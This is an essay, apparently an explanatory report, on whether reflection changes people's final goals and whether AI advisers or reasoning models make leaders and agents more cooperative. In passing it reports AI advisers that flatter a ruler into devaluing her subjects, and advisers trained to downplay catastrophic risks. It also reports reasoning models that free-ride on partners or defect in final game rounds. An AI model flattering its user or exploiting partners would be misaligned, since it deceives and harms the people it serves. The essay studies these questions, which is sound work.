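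Like Hume, Brandt held that beliefs never motivate anyone by themselves. Piper doubts that Brandt's procedure is consistent with this. She imagines a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying of lung cancer, but who can't worry much about something so far off. If knowing this extinguishes her desire to start smoking, her belief changes what she does without the help of any desire she has now.

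The procedure appeals partly because better-informed desires often look like better desires. Loeb (1995) describes cases in which fuller information seems to have produced a better desire. Brandt thought philosophers could replace talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire, in his sense of "rationally".

### Objections to Brandt

Some desires are too deeply ingrained to change when a person learns the facts. Brandt accepted that a desire learned firmly enough in childhood might survive his procedure and so count as rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake. An alcoholic who has lost his job, his family and his friends may know exactly what drink is doing to him and still want it. By Brandt's definition, his desire is rational. A leader's love of dominance, if learned early, could also count as rational.

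Sennett suggests a third category, "non-rational", for desires that facts don't affect. He also cites the philosopher Norman Daniels, who would allow more powerful techniques against clearly mistaken desires. But a therapist who used them would first have to decide which desires were mistaken, and Brandt designed his procedure to avoid depending on anyone's values.

Piper objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. In her view, his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. A medical student who pictured infected wounds often enough might lose her wish to become a surgeon, even though she had never been wrong about wounds. She might keep that wish if she pictured the patients going home instead, and Brandt's instruction to be vivid doesn't tell her how much time to spend on each.

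Sennett similarly argues that drugs and rewards can change desires too, so a desire that changes in response to information was not necessarily flawed. Evidence bears on beliefs because of what beliefs are, and Brandt would need an argument that it bears on desires in the same way.

Brandt's evidence came from research on psychotherapy. Many of the therapies that interested him combined facts with relaxation or hypnosis, techniques he excluded, and Sennett points out that their success doesn't show that the facts would have worked alone. More recent cognitive therapies raise similar doubts. Leder, in *Know Thyself*, accepts that cognitive behavioural therapy is effective but questions whether it works by replacing harmful thoughts and beliefs with better ones, as its theory claims. *Three Problems with the Theory of Cognitive Therapy* notes that rigorous comparisons often find all therapies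 about equally good at reducing symptoms, although some researchers maintain that cognitive therapy does better. Even if it does, these studies could give Brandt only indirect support, because a patient can become less depressed without changing what he wants for its own sake.

### How far deliberation can go

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave reasoning a larger role than Hume did, but tied it to what a person already cares about. In *Internal and External Reasons*, he argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motives, which include loyalties, emotional dispositions and personal projects as well as desires. Sound deliberation corrects mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. It also includes weighing goals against each other and making vague ones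 specific, such as deciding what would make an evening entertaining. Imagination can also give people new desires and destroy old ones.

A person can therefore reason her way to goals very different from those she started with. Someone who joined the family firm to please her parents might imagine forty more years there and leave to teach, while her brother, who has other motives, might think just as carefully and stay. Williams used the example of Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to become a soldier like his ancestors, though he hates everything about military life. If Owen could not deliberate from his own motives to the conclusion that he should join the army, Williams would say that he has no such reason.

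Similarly, a leader who cares nothing for foreigners may be unable to reason her way to caring whether they die, but she may be able to if she prides herself on being fair.

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, replied in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* that Williams's requirement sets no limit on what reason can do. If there are moral principles that belong to reason, any rational person can act on them, whatever else she wants. The capacity to be moved by them would then be among everyone's existing motives. Some people would still fail to act on these principles, just as people in a rage sometimes fail to serve their own ends, but this would not show that the principles gave them no reason to act. Philosophers must therefore find out what principles reason contains before they can say what reason can motivate people to do.

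Kant's best-known proposal is that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A man who plans to borrow money on a false promise to repay it can see that his plan fails this test, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. Korsgaard later argued that reason also supplies an end. She claimed that people who value anything must value their own humanity, roughly their capacity to set ends for themselves, and that this commits them to valuing the humanity of others.

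Many philosophers reject that last step. A selfish leader could agree that her own humanity matters to her but deny that anyone else's has to matter to her. Korsgaard's reply to Williams doesn't depend on this step, but it shows only that reason might move people towards moral ends. If reason does, people who reason well have at least one goal that didn't come from their upbringing or temperament.

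### When the old terms no longer fit

New beliefs can also make it unclear what a goal means. Suppose a man has always refused to eat animals and has assumed that all animals feel pain. Then he reads that oysters, which are animals, have no brain and may feel nothing. He has to decide whether his goal was to spare animals or to avoid causing pain. His earlier thinking may not settle this, because he never had to tell the two apart.

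Peter de Blanc described this problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's utility function may assign values to the states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model whose states don't match the old ones, it can't evaluate its plans until it has reinterpreted its goal. Conditionalising doesn't solve this, because it only changes the probabilities of states already in the old model.

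The agent can try to translate. For each new state $t$, it decides how closely $t$ corresponds to each old state $s$, expresses this as weights $\phi(s \mid t)$ that add up to 1, and calculates

$$U_{\text{new}}(t) = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid t)\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

Suppose the man's old values were −10 for eating an animal that feels pain and 0 for eating a plant that doesn't. If he treats an oyster as half like each, eating one is worth −5. If he decides that only pain matters, it is worth 0. De Blanc suggests looking for a translation that makes the old and new models behave as similarly as possible. When several translations do this about equally well, the old utility function can't determine which to use, since it assigns no values to the new states.

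The choice can have serious consequences. A ruler who has always wanted to defend his race might learn that biologists do not divide humanity into races. He could drop the goal, or he could redefine his race by language or religion and persecute a different set of people.

### Is there always a deeper goal?

A follower of Hume can redescribe nearly all these cases as reasoning about how to meet a goal the person already had. On this account, Kate wanted a purpose and found one in surgery, and the man with the oysters wanted to be kind and worked out what kindness required. Piper makes a similar argument about Brandt, who expected people who had been through his procedure to choose a utilitarian moral code for their society. She thinks their existing benevolence, not the procedure, would determine this choice.

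Sometimes the two descriptions make the same predictions. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of someone who thinks she loves orange juice until she discovers that she hates the taste of many brands. She will stop buying those brands whether she wanted juice only as a means to a delicious flavour or wanted it for itself and was wrong about how much.

A Humean can also win the argument by definition. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) holds that something matters to a person if picturing it fully would please her under suitable conditions, such as being sober and calm. By this definition, if the woman with the savings pictures her bank balance this way and feels nothing, she never really wanted it, and Brandt's procedure has revealed her goals without changing them. Fehige is trying to say what people have reason to do, and he deliberately separates desires from tendencies to act, so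 his definition is less useful for predicting what people will do. Something kept this woman from taking holidays for thirty years, and if the procedure removed it, she will act differently.

A deeper goal explains a change only if an observer could have identified it beforehand and used it to predict something else. If Kate wants only prestige, she should leave surgery for a more prestigious job. If she wants only a purpose, she should be just as content with another absorbing career. If she turns down both and still wants to operate after she has stopped worrying about prestige and purpose, then surgery is a final goal for her, even though older wants led her to it.

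Another test is to present the same arguments in different orders to two people with the same goals. If a deeper goal fixed the outcome, they should want the same thing after hearing all the arguments. If they reflected equally well and still settled on different final goals, the goals they started with did not determine the outcome. In practice, no two people start with exactly the same goals, so researchers would have to randomly assign many people to each order and compare the groups.

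Schmidtz and Williams can agree with Hume that every such change begins from something the person already wants. Korsgaard denies this. But knowing where a goal came from may not help much in predicting what the person will do next. Kate, for example, will now make sacrifices for surgery that her teenage wish for a career would not have justified.

### Revision in any direction

People who revise their goals judge possible changes by what they care about at the time. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, yet people who reflect on their lives would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm and egg clinics.

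Small accidents may also lead people to different philosophies. The same supplement mentions several adults who trace their philosophy to a single thought they had at about six, and who doubt they would have had it on another day. Such memories are weak evidence, but they fit the case of the three jobs, where several repairs are equally consistent and something other than consistency must determine which one a person adopts.

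Some of these changes are for the better, as when people who cared only about their own tribe come to care about the enslaved members of another. But reflection can also remove restraints. An official may recoil from ordering air strikes because she saw a man beaten when she was four. Brandt's procedure might weaken that association by helping her distinguish a street fight from a military operation, but it would also require her to picture the people under the bombs. If she cares about them, she may still refuse, for a better reason. She will find it easier to give the order if only her childhood horror was stopping her.

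## The case that AI advisers would make powerful people act better

Reflection can remove a leader's restraints as well as her prejudices, so an adviser that only encouraged her to reflect would be risky. Most hopes for AI advisers are instead that they might show leaders dangers they had overlooked, or agreements that would give them more than a fight would. Leaders could act on either without wanting anything new. Some writers also hope that good advice would make leaders wiser, or that years of conversation with an honest adviser would make them kinder, but these hopes depend at least partly on leaders' final goals changing.

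### Seeing further ahead

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a series of articles from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes tools that developers could build with AI systems available now or soon. One tool would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine answers questions about the present. Suppose a minister asks how good British AI will be in two years. The system would turn her question into several precise ones, such as whether a British company will have one of the ten best models on a particular test. For each, it would look up how often similar things have happened, look for other evidence, possibly in her own files, and estimate a probability. It would explain the estimates and warn her where the precise questions might not cover what she wanted to know.

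Forethought wants such a system to match superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, and believes that current AI already does about as well as strong human forecasters. Progress could be quick because developers can check forecasts against what eventually happens and train their systems on the results. But past cases are least useful for predicting unprecedented events, and a minister deciding whether to race for a new technology may be facing one.

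Another tool would automate scenario planning. The user describes a situation and a possible response. Language models then play the main actors, while another part of the system, the game master, decides what follows from each move. After hundreds of runs, the user learns how often each outcome occurred and which moments most affected the result. But nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and if the game master consistently underestimates how angrily rivals react, all the runs will share the mistake. Forethought suggests testing the method on past events, using models trained only on text from before they happened.

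Both tools would change a leader's beliefs but not her goals. As in the technology race, better forecasts could restrain one leader, make no difference to another and lead a third to gamble.

Forethought warns that its tools could empower bad actors as much as anybody else, for example by helping someone plan how to benefit herself at everyone else's expense. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest could also use their better forecasts to outmanoeuvre or manipulate the rest. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people had them, but it calls this a judgement worth revisiting.

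If many people did have these tools, a third one could restrain leaders in another way, by analysing public records so that anyone reading about a decision could see who stood to gain from it. A leader who expected voters to see through a self-serving decision might not make it, even though she still wanted to. She would also have more reason to be selective about what she made public, and Forethought admits that people with private information would keep a big advantage.

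### Help with reflection

Forethought also describes tools that would help people make decisions they will still endorse later. One, a "guardian angel", would run in the background of a user's email and documents and check for signs that she was tired, hurried or upset. If she seemed about to do something rash or unkind, it would prompt her with a question or suggest waiting, rewriting the message or consulting a colleague. A leader might put off sending an ultimatum until morning and then not send it. On Hume's account, this need not involve any change in her goals.

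"Reflection scaffolding" would be more like a coach. It would learn about the user from her journals, voice notes and conversations, and let her do most of the talking. Now and then it would repeat something she had said, ask a question, or object to something that seemed wrong. It would also help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want, and suggest small experiments to try before the next conversation.

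A minister might discover in this way that she had pursued the race only because her colleagues expected it. But she might also discover that she never really cared about foreigners and only thought she should, and stop letting that hold her back. Forethought acknowledges that people can fully endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but is still inclined to think the world is better off when people decide well by their own standards.

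### When agreement pays better

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argued that AI could make cooperation the best choice even for rivals who care only about their own gains. Two countries dividing a fixed stock of resources can gain only at each other's expense. But if AI is about to multiply the total a thousandfold, each can become far richer without taking anything from the other, and a fight would put those gains at risk.

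Drexler assumes that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so every doubling adds the same value. Suppose two leaders each hold half of all resources, and the total is about to grow by a factor of $g$. A leader who keeps an equal share gains $\ln g$. One who takes 90% gains $\ln(1.8\,g)$, because 90% is 1.8 times a half.

| Growth of the total | Gain from an equal share | Gain from taking 90% | Rival's gain or loss if she takes 90% |
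|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| By half | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| A thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

Taking 90% always adds the same 0.59, but the equal share that she risks by trying gets more valuable as the total grows. If $p$ is the chance that she fails and both sides end up where they started, she should try only when

$$p < \frac{\ln 1.8}{\ln(1.8\,g)}$$

She should try unless the chance of failure is above 59% with 50% growth, or above 8% with thousandfold growth. She should be even more cautious if failure could also lead to a war that left both sides poorer.

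In the technology race, the leader valued winning at 100 and catastrophe at 0. If winning means taking 90% and 0 means ending up where she started, the equal share is worth 41 to her if resources grow by half and 92 if they grow a thousandfold. She values resources the same way in both cases, but the agreement offers her far more when growth is higher. An observer who saw only that she now preferred agreement might easily think she had become less greedy.

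The argument works only if leaders see the whole expansion coming and make one decision about it. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth would multiply the total almost a thousandfold, but a leader who considered each round separately would keep facing the 59% threshold. In a 2024 article with the same title as his talk, Drexler stresses that the prospects and their implications have to be understood in advance. In the talk, he recommended that governments and unofficial negotiators draft agreements early, while great abundance still sounds like science fiction, and have them ready for when events force leaders to take it seriously. An AI adviser would help if it could make the prospect believable sooner.

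Drexler also recognises that some people want things that growth can't supply. Rich people could stay richer than everyone else while the poorest lived very well, so growth offers something to people who care about rank, but he regards the desire for power over others as a remaining problem. If a leader cares only about her share of the total, $g$ drops out of her calculation, and a thousandfold expansion gives her no extra reason to cooperate. A leader who wants resources for her own safety might also fear what a rival would do with 500 times as much as both sides have now. Drexler believes that defences could make both sides secure even if their resources were unequal, but he leaves the details to further work.

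### Wisdom as a skill

To act better, leaders who want power over others would have to change more than their forecasts. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), a group of psychologists and computer scientists, argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that AI systems have become smarter without becoming much wiser, and that wiser ones would be safer and better at cooperating. They treat wisdom mostly as a set of skills for problems too messy to solve by calculation. Some of these problems involve values that can't be compared on a common scale, some have more possible outcomes than anyone can list, and some involve choices that will change what the person wants, as the leader's retreat would have done.

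Rules of thumb, stories and formal analysis often suggest conflicting answers. Wise people manage these answers well, partly by knowing the limits of their knowledge, seeking other perspectives and balancing competing interests. In one of the article's examples, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history.

Johnson and colleagues would rather teach AI systems these strategies than give them the "right" values, since people disagree about which values are right and today's values may be mistaken. For instance, an AI system might hold back from an action that is harmful by some people's norms but acceptable by others', and learn more about why they disagree.

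It is unclear whether a leader who learned these skills from an adviser would care more about other people. In a preprint of the article, Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that people with these skills are more oriented towards the common good, and suggest that wise AI might be too. But the skills may not be what makes people care, since someone who already cares about others has more reason to ask what they think. Some of the connection may also come from the definition, because most theories of wisdom count concern for the common good as part of wisdom.

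The published article suggests an explanation that requires no change of goals. When people deal with each other repeatedly, or when their reputations matter, looking after the common good may be the best policy even for a selfish person. An adviser could teach a selfish leader this, and she would cooperate as long as it benefited her. She would probably stop if she became sure nobody would find out.

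Another of the article's examples is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have caused it. This exercise would help a terrible candidate as much as a good one. The preprint leaves open whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends, and whether people who relied on a wise machine would become wiser or let their own judgement decline.

### Advice that everyone shares

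In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that advisers could help humanity avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems and their abilities grow very fast. People would have to trust their advisers, and the advisers would have to deserve that trust by using reliable methods to find out what is true. The advisers would also need enough methods in common for people to trust the reasoning of one another's advisers. Under these conditions, he argues, the advisers would warn people if an explosion were dangerous, and humanity could act together on the warning.

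In one of his scenarios, everyone in the world has an adviser. Most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion, and their advisers tell them so. People also realise that everyone else is getting similar advice. Someone who privately opposes the race may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, but once people know that others agree, opposition spreads quickly. A large majority from many backgrounds then stops the race.

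In his other scenario, the advisers serve governments. Each government may be tempted to sabotage its rivals' AI before one of them gains a decisive lead. Shared advice would help leaders understand their situation and make them less likely to blunder into a catastrophe. The advisers would also recommend hardware and institutions for checking that everyone keeps an agreement.

Neither scenario requires anyone's final goals to change. But Goldhaber's claim that shared advice would turn a contest into cooperation is true only of some contests. If each government would rather hold back together than race alone, the main obstacle is fear of the other side, which shared knowledge might remove. If each would rather race while the other holds back, they are in a social dilemma, in which each gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. Leaders who understood this perfectly would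 still race unless they could catch and punish cheating, so the recommendations about checking agreements would matter more than the shared understanding.

Forethought proposes tools for that too, including software that would negotiate for each side and monitoring systems that would confirm compliance without revealing secrets. In the introduction to its series, Forethought concedes that very deep disagreements about values might remain.

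Goldhaber himself worries that advisers might tell people what they already believe, that AI companies might train the advisers to play down catastrophic risks, and that nobody may be able to check whether their advice is wise. He also insists that nobody should build advisers to argue for a halt, because people would have no reason to trust advice that the developers had decided beforehand. His advisers must therefore be free to conclude that the race is safe, and that conclusion could make leaders bolder.

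### A ruler without rivals

Leaders in all these proposals have rivals, allies or voters to consider. In a 2026 online debate, two writers discussed a ruler who has none of these. They asked how risky it would be if superintelligent AI obeyed one person or a small group. They spent about a month revising their statements in response to each other's, and still disagreed when they published them. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, or that it follow human morality instead of anyone's orders.

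The optimist thinks that people's ethics depend heavily on their circumstances and that most people are kind when they feel safe. He blames much of the cruelty of rulers on fear, competition and bad information. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be safe and well informed, and could make everybody rich at almost no cost to herself. Over decades or centuries, she would hear criticism and discuss it with an honest adviser. He expects that this would make most people's values more consistent, and that they would come to care about everyone's freedom and wellbeing while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. He admits that a person whose values were bad overall would become more dangerous by becoming more consistent.

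He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10%, mainly because the ruler might be a sadist or have no empathy. These are guesses that aren't based on data or a model, and he says he is very uncertain and has spent limited time on the question.

This argument depends on the ruler's values changing. The optimist says that the long-term outcome depends less on what she wants when she takes power than on what she wants after long reflection. Yet in the comments he says that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values, because ordinary goodwill would be enough. A ruler who wanted people to do well even slightly more than she wanted them to suffer could tell the AI to make their lives better.

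The appeal to goodwill is easier to defend because, like Drexler's argument, it requires only enough abundance that a ruler can be generous while giving up little. But the ruler must also have no other goal that conflicts with her subjects' welfare. A sceptic points out that a well-meaning ruler could still impose her religion or ideology on everyone. Abundance would not stop her, because her subjects' freedom to disagree is not something she can buy more of. She would have to want something different, so the argument would again depend on reflection.

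The sceptic argues that people have usually treated others worse when they had more power over them and were less accountable to them. A ruler who didn't need her subjects' labour might prefer to replace them with creatures she liked better. He also expects her values to change, but for the worse. Rulers like advisers who agree with them, and after years of flattery from an AI she might come to see other people as less important, or even less real. If there were several such rulers, the ones who cared least about ordinary people would have an advantage, because helping them uses resources.

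One commenter objected that a comfortable ruler might never examine her life. People often do so because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with endless entertainment could put it off forever. The commenter took the optimist to be assuming that she has some small chance each day of asking the AI to help her become wiser. If that chance is, to invent a number, 1 in 10,000, she has about a 97% chance of asking within a century. But she might first ask for some other change to her mind that permanently removed her interest in becoming wiser. If the daily chance of that is 3 in 10,000, the chance that she asks for wisdom first is only 25%, however long she rules.

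The same commenter argued that the adviser's outlook would shape what the ruler concluded on reflection. An AI that liked to point out contradictions might lead her towards the optimist's position. Another might tell her, correctly, that she would be happier if she studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. Both could be honest and still leave her with different goals, because each has to choose which questions to raise.

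The optimist thinks a capable AI would flatter the ruler only if she asked it to, and that she would find it hard to deceive herself because she would remember asking. But he also says that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this would lead rulers to tell their AI to flatter them. If he is right about that, the ruler may not keep an honest adviser long enough to become better.

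### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about how people behave, so evidence could help settle them. Goldhaber expects rivals who understand their situation better to cooperate more, but they might also notice more opportunities to cheat. Those who hope reflection will make people act better assume that someone who accepts a moral argument will act on it, even against her own interests.

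The optimist also expects people with ordinary goodwill to want similar things after enough thought, while the commenter thinks they could end up wanting almost anything. All the hopeful proposals work only if leaders listen to advice they dislike, but the sceptic expects leaders to choose an adviser that agrees with them.

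## Whether thinking harder makes people and AI models more cooperative

Goldhaber expects rivals who understand their situation better to cooperate more. Researchers have tested narrower versions of this claim with games in which each player can gain by not cooperating. Some studies compare people who decide quickly with people who take their time, and others compare AI models that write out their reasoning with models that answer at once. A purely selfish player has good reason to cooperate in only some of these games, so comparing results across them can help show whether extra thought changes what a player wants or only how she tries to get it.

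### One round or many

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. For an experiment with AI models, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, set these payoffs:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 5 points each | 2 for the first, 7 for the second |
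| First player defects | 7 for the first, 2 for the second | 3 points each |

Each player does better by defecting, getting 7 points instead of 5 if the other cooperates and 3 instead of 2 if the other defects. But if both follow this reasoning, they get 3 points each instead of the 5 they would get if both cooperated.

In a public goods game, a group faces the same problem. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common fund. The researchers double the fund and share it equally, so 100 points in the fund return 50 to every player, including the contributor. Everyone ends up with 200 points if all four contribute and with 100 if nobody does. A player who keeps her points while the other three contribute ends up with 250.

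Someone who plays a game once with a stranger, understands the rules and still cooperates must want something besides her own points. She may care about the stranger or about fairness, or have a rule against letting people down.

Repetition gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate too. Suppose the other player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good, and that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another. Cooperating throughout earns 5 points a round, or $5/(1-\delta)$ on average. Defecting at once earns 7 points and then 3 in every later round. A selfish player should therefore cooperate if

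$$\frac{5}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 7 + \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is true whenever $\delta$ is at least one half. If the chance of another round is 99%, she can expect 500 points from cooperating and 304 from defecting.

A known last round changes this. Against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies her previous move, a player who cooperates in all 20 rounds gets 100 points. She gets 102 if she defects in the last round only, and 64 if she defects throughout. So a selfish player who expects her partner to reciprocate will behave well for 19 rounds and cheat in the twentieth, when nobody can punish her. (If both players expect this of each other, they have reason to cheat in the nineteenth round as well, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.)

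In the human data that *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses for comparison, players cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Selfish planning could explain much of this difference. It less easily explains why players still cooperated when partners changed, although some of them may have misread the game.

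### Quick decisions and slow ones

In 2012 the psychologists David Rand and Joshua Greene and the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak asked whether people are selfish first and generous on reflection, or the reverse. *Follow the heart or the head?*, a review of research on emotion and thought, explains that time to think should make people cooperate more if their first impulse is selfish, and less if it is cooperative. The researchers had strangers play a public goods game once, for money, in groups of four, with some required to decide quickly and others required to wait. Those who decided quickly contributed 15.31 percentage points more than those who had to wait.

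*Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) argues that people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them outside the laboratory. When they stop to think, they notice that the habit won't benefit them with a stranger they will never meet again. On this account, thinking corrects a mistake about means without making them more selfish. This fits the finding that time pressure has less effect on people who have played such games before, since they have already learned that selfishness benefits them there.

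Rand's 2016 meta-analysis supported the theory, but a joint test published in 2017 cast doubt on the original finding. Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen of Erasmus University Rotterdam proposed the test, in which research teams ran 21 replications of the key experiment using methods they had committed to beforehand. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined the results. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the only ones the 2012 analysis had counted, the hurried group again contributed more, by 10.37 percentage points. But when the analysts counted everyone, time pressure had little or no effect (Medical Xpress, 2017).

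Excluding participants who miss the deadline can make time pressure seem to increase cooperation when it has no effect. Suppose that in a hypothetical study, half the participants are quick and give 60% of their money, while the other half are slow and give 40%, regardless of how long they have to decide. If the slow participants miss the deadline and the researchers exclude them, the hurried group averages 60%. Almost everyone can follow an instruction to wait, so the other group keeps both kinds of people and averages 50%. The study then shows a ten-point difference even though time pressure didn't change anyone's decision. The *Registered Replication Report* concludes that its results are consistent with this kind of bias and no causal effect of time pressure on cooperation.

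Smaller studies have found effects in both directions. Cone and Rand found that time pressure raised cooperation when they presented the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard wording. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, objected that people in earlier experiments could study the instructions for as long as they liked before a ten-second time limit began. When they applied the deadline to the instruction page, cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma fell. People's very first impulse may be selfish, or people who have barely read the rules may not be able to tell which option helps the other player.

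The effect of thinking longer may depend on what people wanted to begin with. According to *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, generous people cooperated less the longer they took to decide, while selfish people's cooperation did not vary with decision time. The data are correlational, and some generous people may have been slow because they were already unsure whether to cooperate. But the paper suggests a plausible explanation. Generous people mostly cooperate on condition that others do, and thinking about the game may make them doubt that others will. If so, they stop contributing because they expect less of others, though they care about the group as much as before. An adviser could have the same effect on a well-meaning leader by persuading her, rightly or wrongly, that her rivals were about to cheat.

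### What happens when a model writes out its reasoning

Researchers can control deliberation more closely in AI models than in people. They can run the same model many times, with and without written reasoning, and give it no memory of earlier trials.

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in the one-shot public goods game. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when they asked it for a decision, but in 33 when they had it work through 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

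GPT-4o supplied the steps itself. In one five-step trial, it clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, and finally considered uncertainty and made sure it was serving its own interest. The instructions gave the payoffs and described everything else, including good strategies and any future interaction, as uncertain. They did not include any direction to be self-interested. The extra steps therefore supplied a goal the researchers hadn't set, as well as the means to it, perhaps because a model that treats the game as an exercise takes the aim to be scoring as many points as possible.

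Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96, and its reasoning counterpart in 3. DeepSeek's ordinary model cooperated in 3, and its reasoning model in none. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in all 100 games without extended thinking and in 96 with it. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of thinking, because it switches thinking on and off in a single model, while the models in the other pairs may also differ in how their developers trained them.

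The dictator game is better evidence about aims. One player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. The partner makes no move, so the choice doesn't depend on whether the partner would cooperate. Claude gave away 41 points on average without extended thinking and 32 with it, while GPT-4o gave 50 and o1 gave 42. The mention of uncertain future interaction means a player might still give in the hope of a favour in return. Even so, these gifts are about as close as the experiments come to measuring how much weight a player gives to someone else's interests, and reasoning reduced that weight but didn't eliminate it.

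In a further experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds in groups of four. Groups of only GPT-4o earned more than five times as much as groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but GPT-4o's contributions then fell, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less. Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell the models that the game would last ten rounds, partly because the models' training data may have included the idea that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. The result therefore shows how o1 behaves when it isn't told that the game will continue, not that it would fail to see the benefit of cooperating if it were told.

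### Punishment, and cooperation by mistake

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave AI models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. An agent could punish another by spending one token to take three from it. Each agent had 20 tokens per round to contribute or keep, and the researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the total among its members.

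Sanctions can make contributing worthwhile for a selfish agent. If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, one that contributes nothing earns about 15 tokens more, before any punishment, than one that contributes all 20. It would lose 18 tokens if each of the other six spent one token on punishing it.

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment this design copies. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and gave five or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

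Some of Llama's cooperation seems to rest on weak arithmetic. In one round, it explained that contributing everything would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff, but in a full group of seven, each token it contributes returns only about 0.23 of a token to it. It also gave a better argument, that a large contribution might influence how others rewarded it. In a group without sanctions, o1-mini concluded that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff, which was correct for that round. Cooperation that depends on a miscalculation will disappear once the error is corrected, whatever the decision-maker's goals.

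One result from the same experiment doesn't fit well with the paper's title. OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how long it reasons, and it contributed more on the higher ones, giving 9.3 tokens on low, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. The group's results did not improve with the extra giving. On the high setting, the agents earned about 37 tokens a round each, less than the 40 they would have had if none of them had contributed, rewarded or punished. They also punished more, relative to how often they rewarded, than any other model in the study, which may explain the low earnings. The high setting was run only once, so its result deserves little weight by itself.

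### The models of 2026

De Melo and colleagues found no general fall in cooperation as developers built reasoning into all their leading systems. A fall would be expected if longer reasoning simply made models selfish. In their experiment, models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. The older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o cooperated 57% and 43% of the time. Among the newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, GPT-5.2 54% and Gemini 3 52%.

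The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners, who always rewarded cooperation and often overlooked a defection, but only 18% of the time with extortionate partners, who cooperated just enough to keep the other side cooperating.

De Melo and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did. In this "harmony game", selfish and generous players should both cooperate. The older models still cooperated only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o, for example, once defected because both players had defected in the previous round and doing so again seemed safer. The newer models cooperated every time. So the older models had been failing to serve their own interests as well as those of others, and better reasoning fixed the first problem.

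The last round reveals more about why a model cooperates, because a selfish player could reciprocate for 19 rounds to keep its partner cooperating but would defect in round 20. Paired with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated in that round, while GPT-5.2 always defected, as a selfish player would. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often when the partner had shown friendly emotions in the pictures of its face that the models saw after every round.

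Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a wider survey of 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, whereas people typically cooperate in 10 to 20%. Affonso suggests that cooperation is a final goal (a "terminal value") for Claude, but concedes that Claude may just not be inclined to apply backward induction, or reasoning back from the last round, to cooperation. The same doubt would apply to a person who kept her word in the last round, because she might be loyal or might not have counted the rounds.

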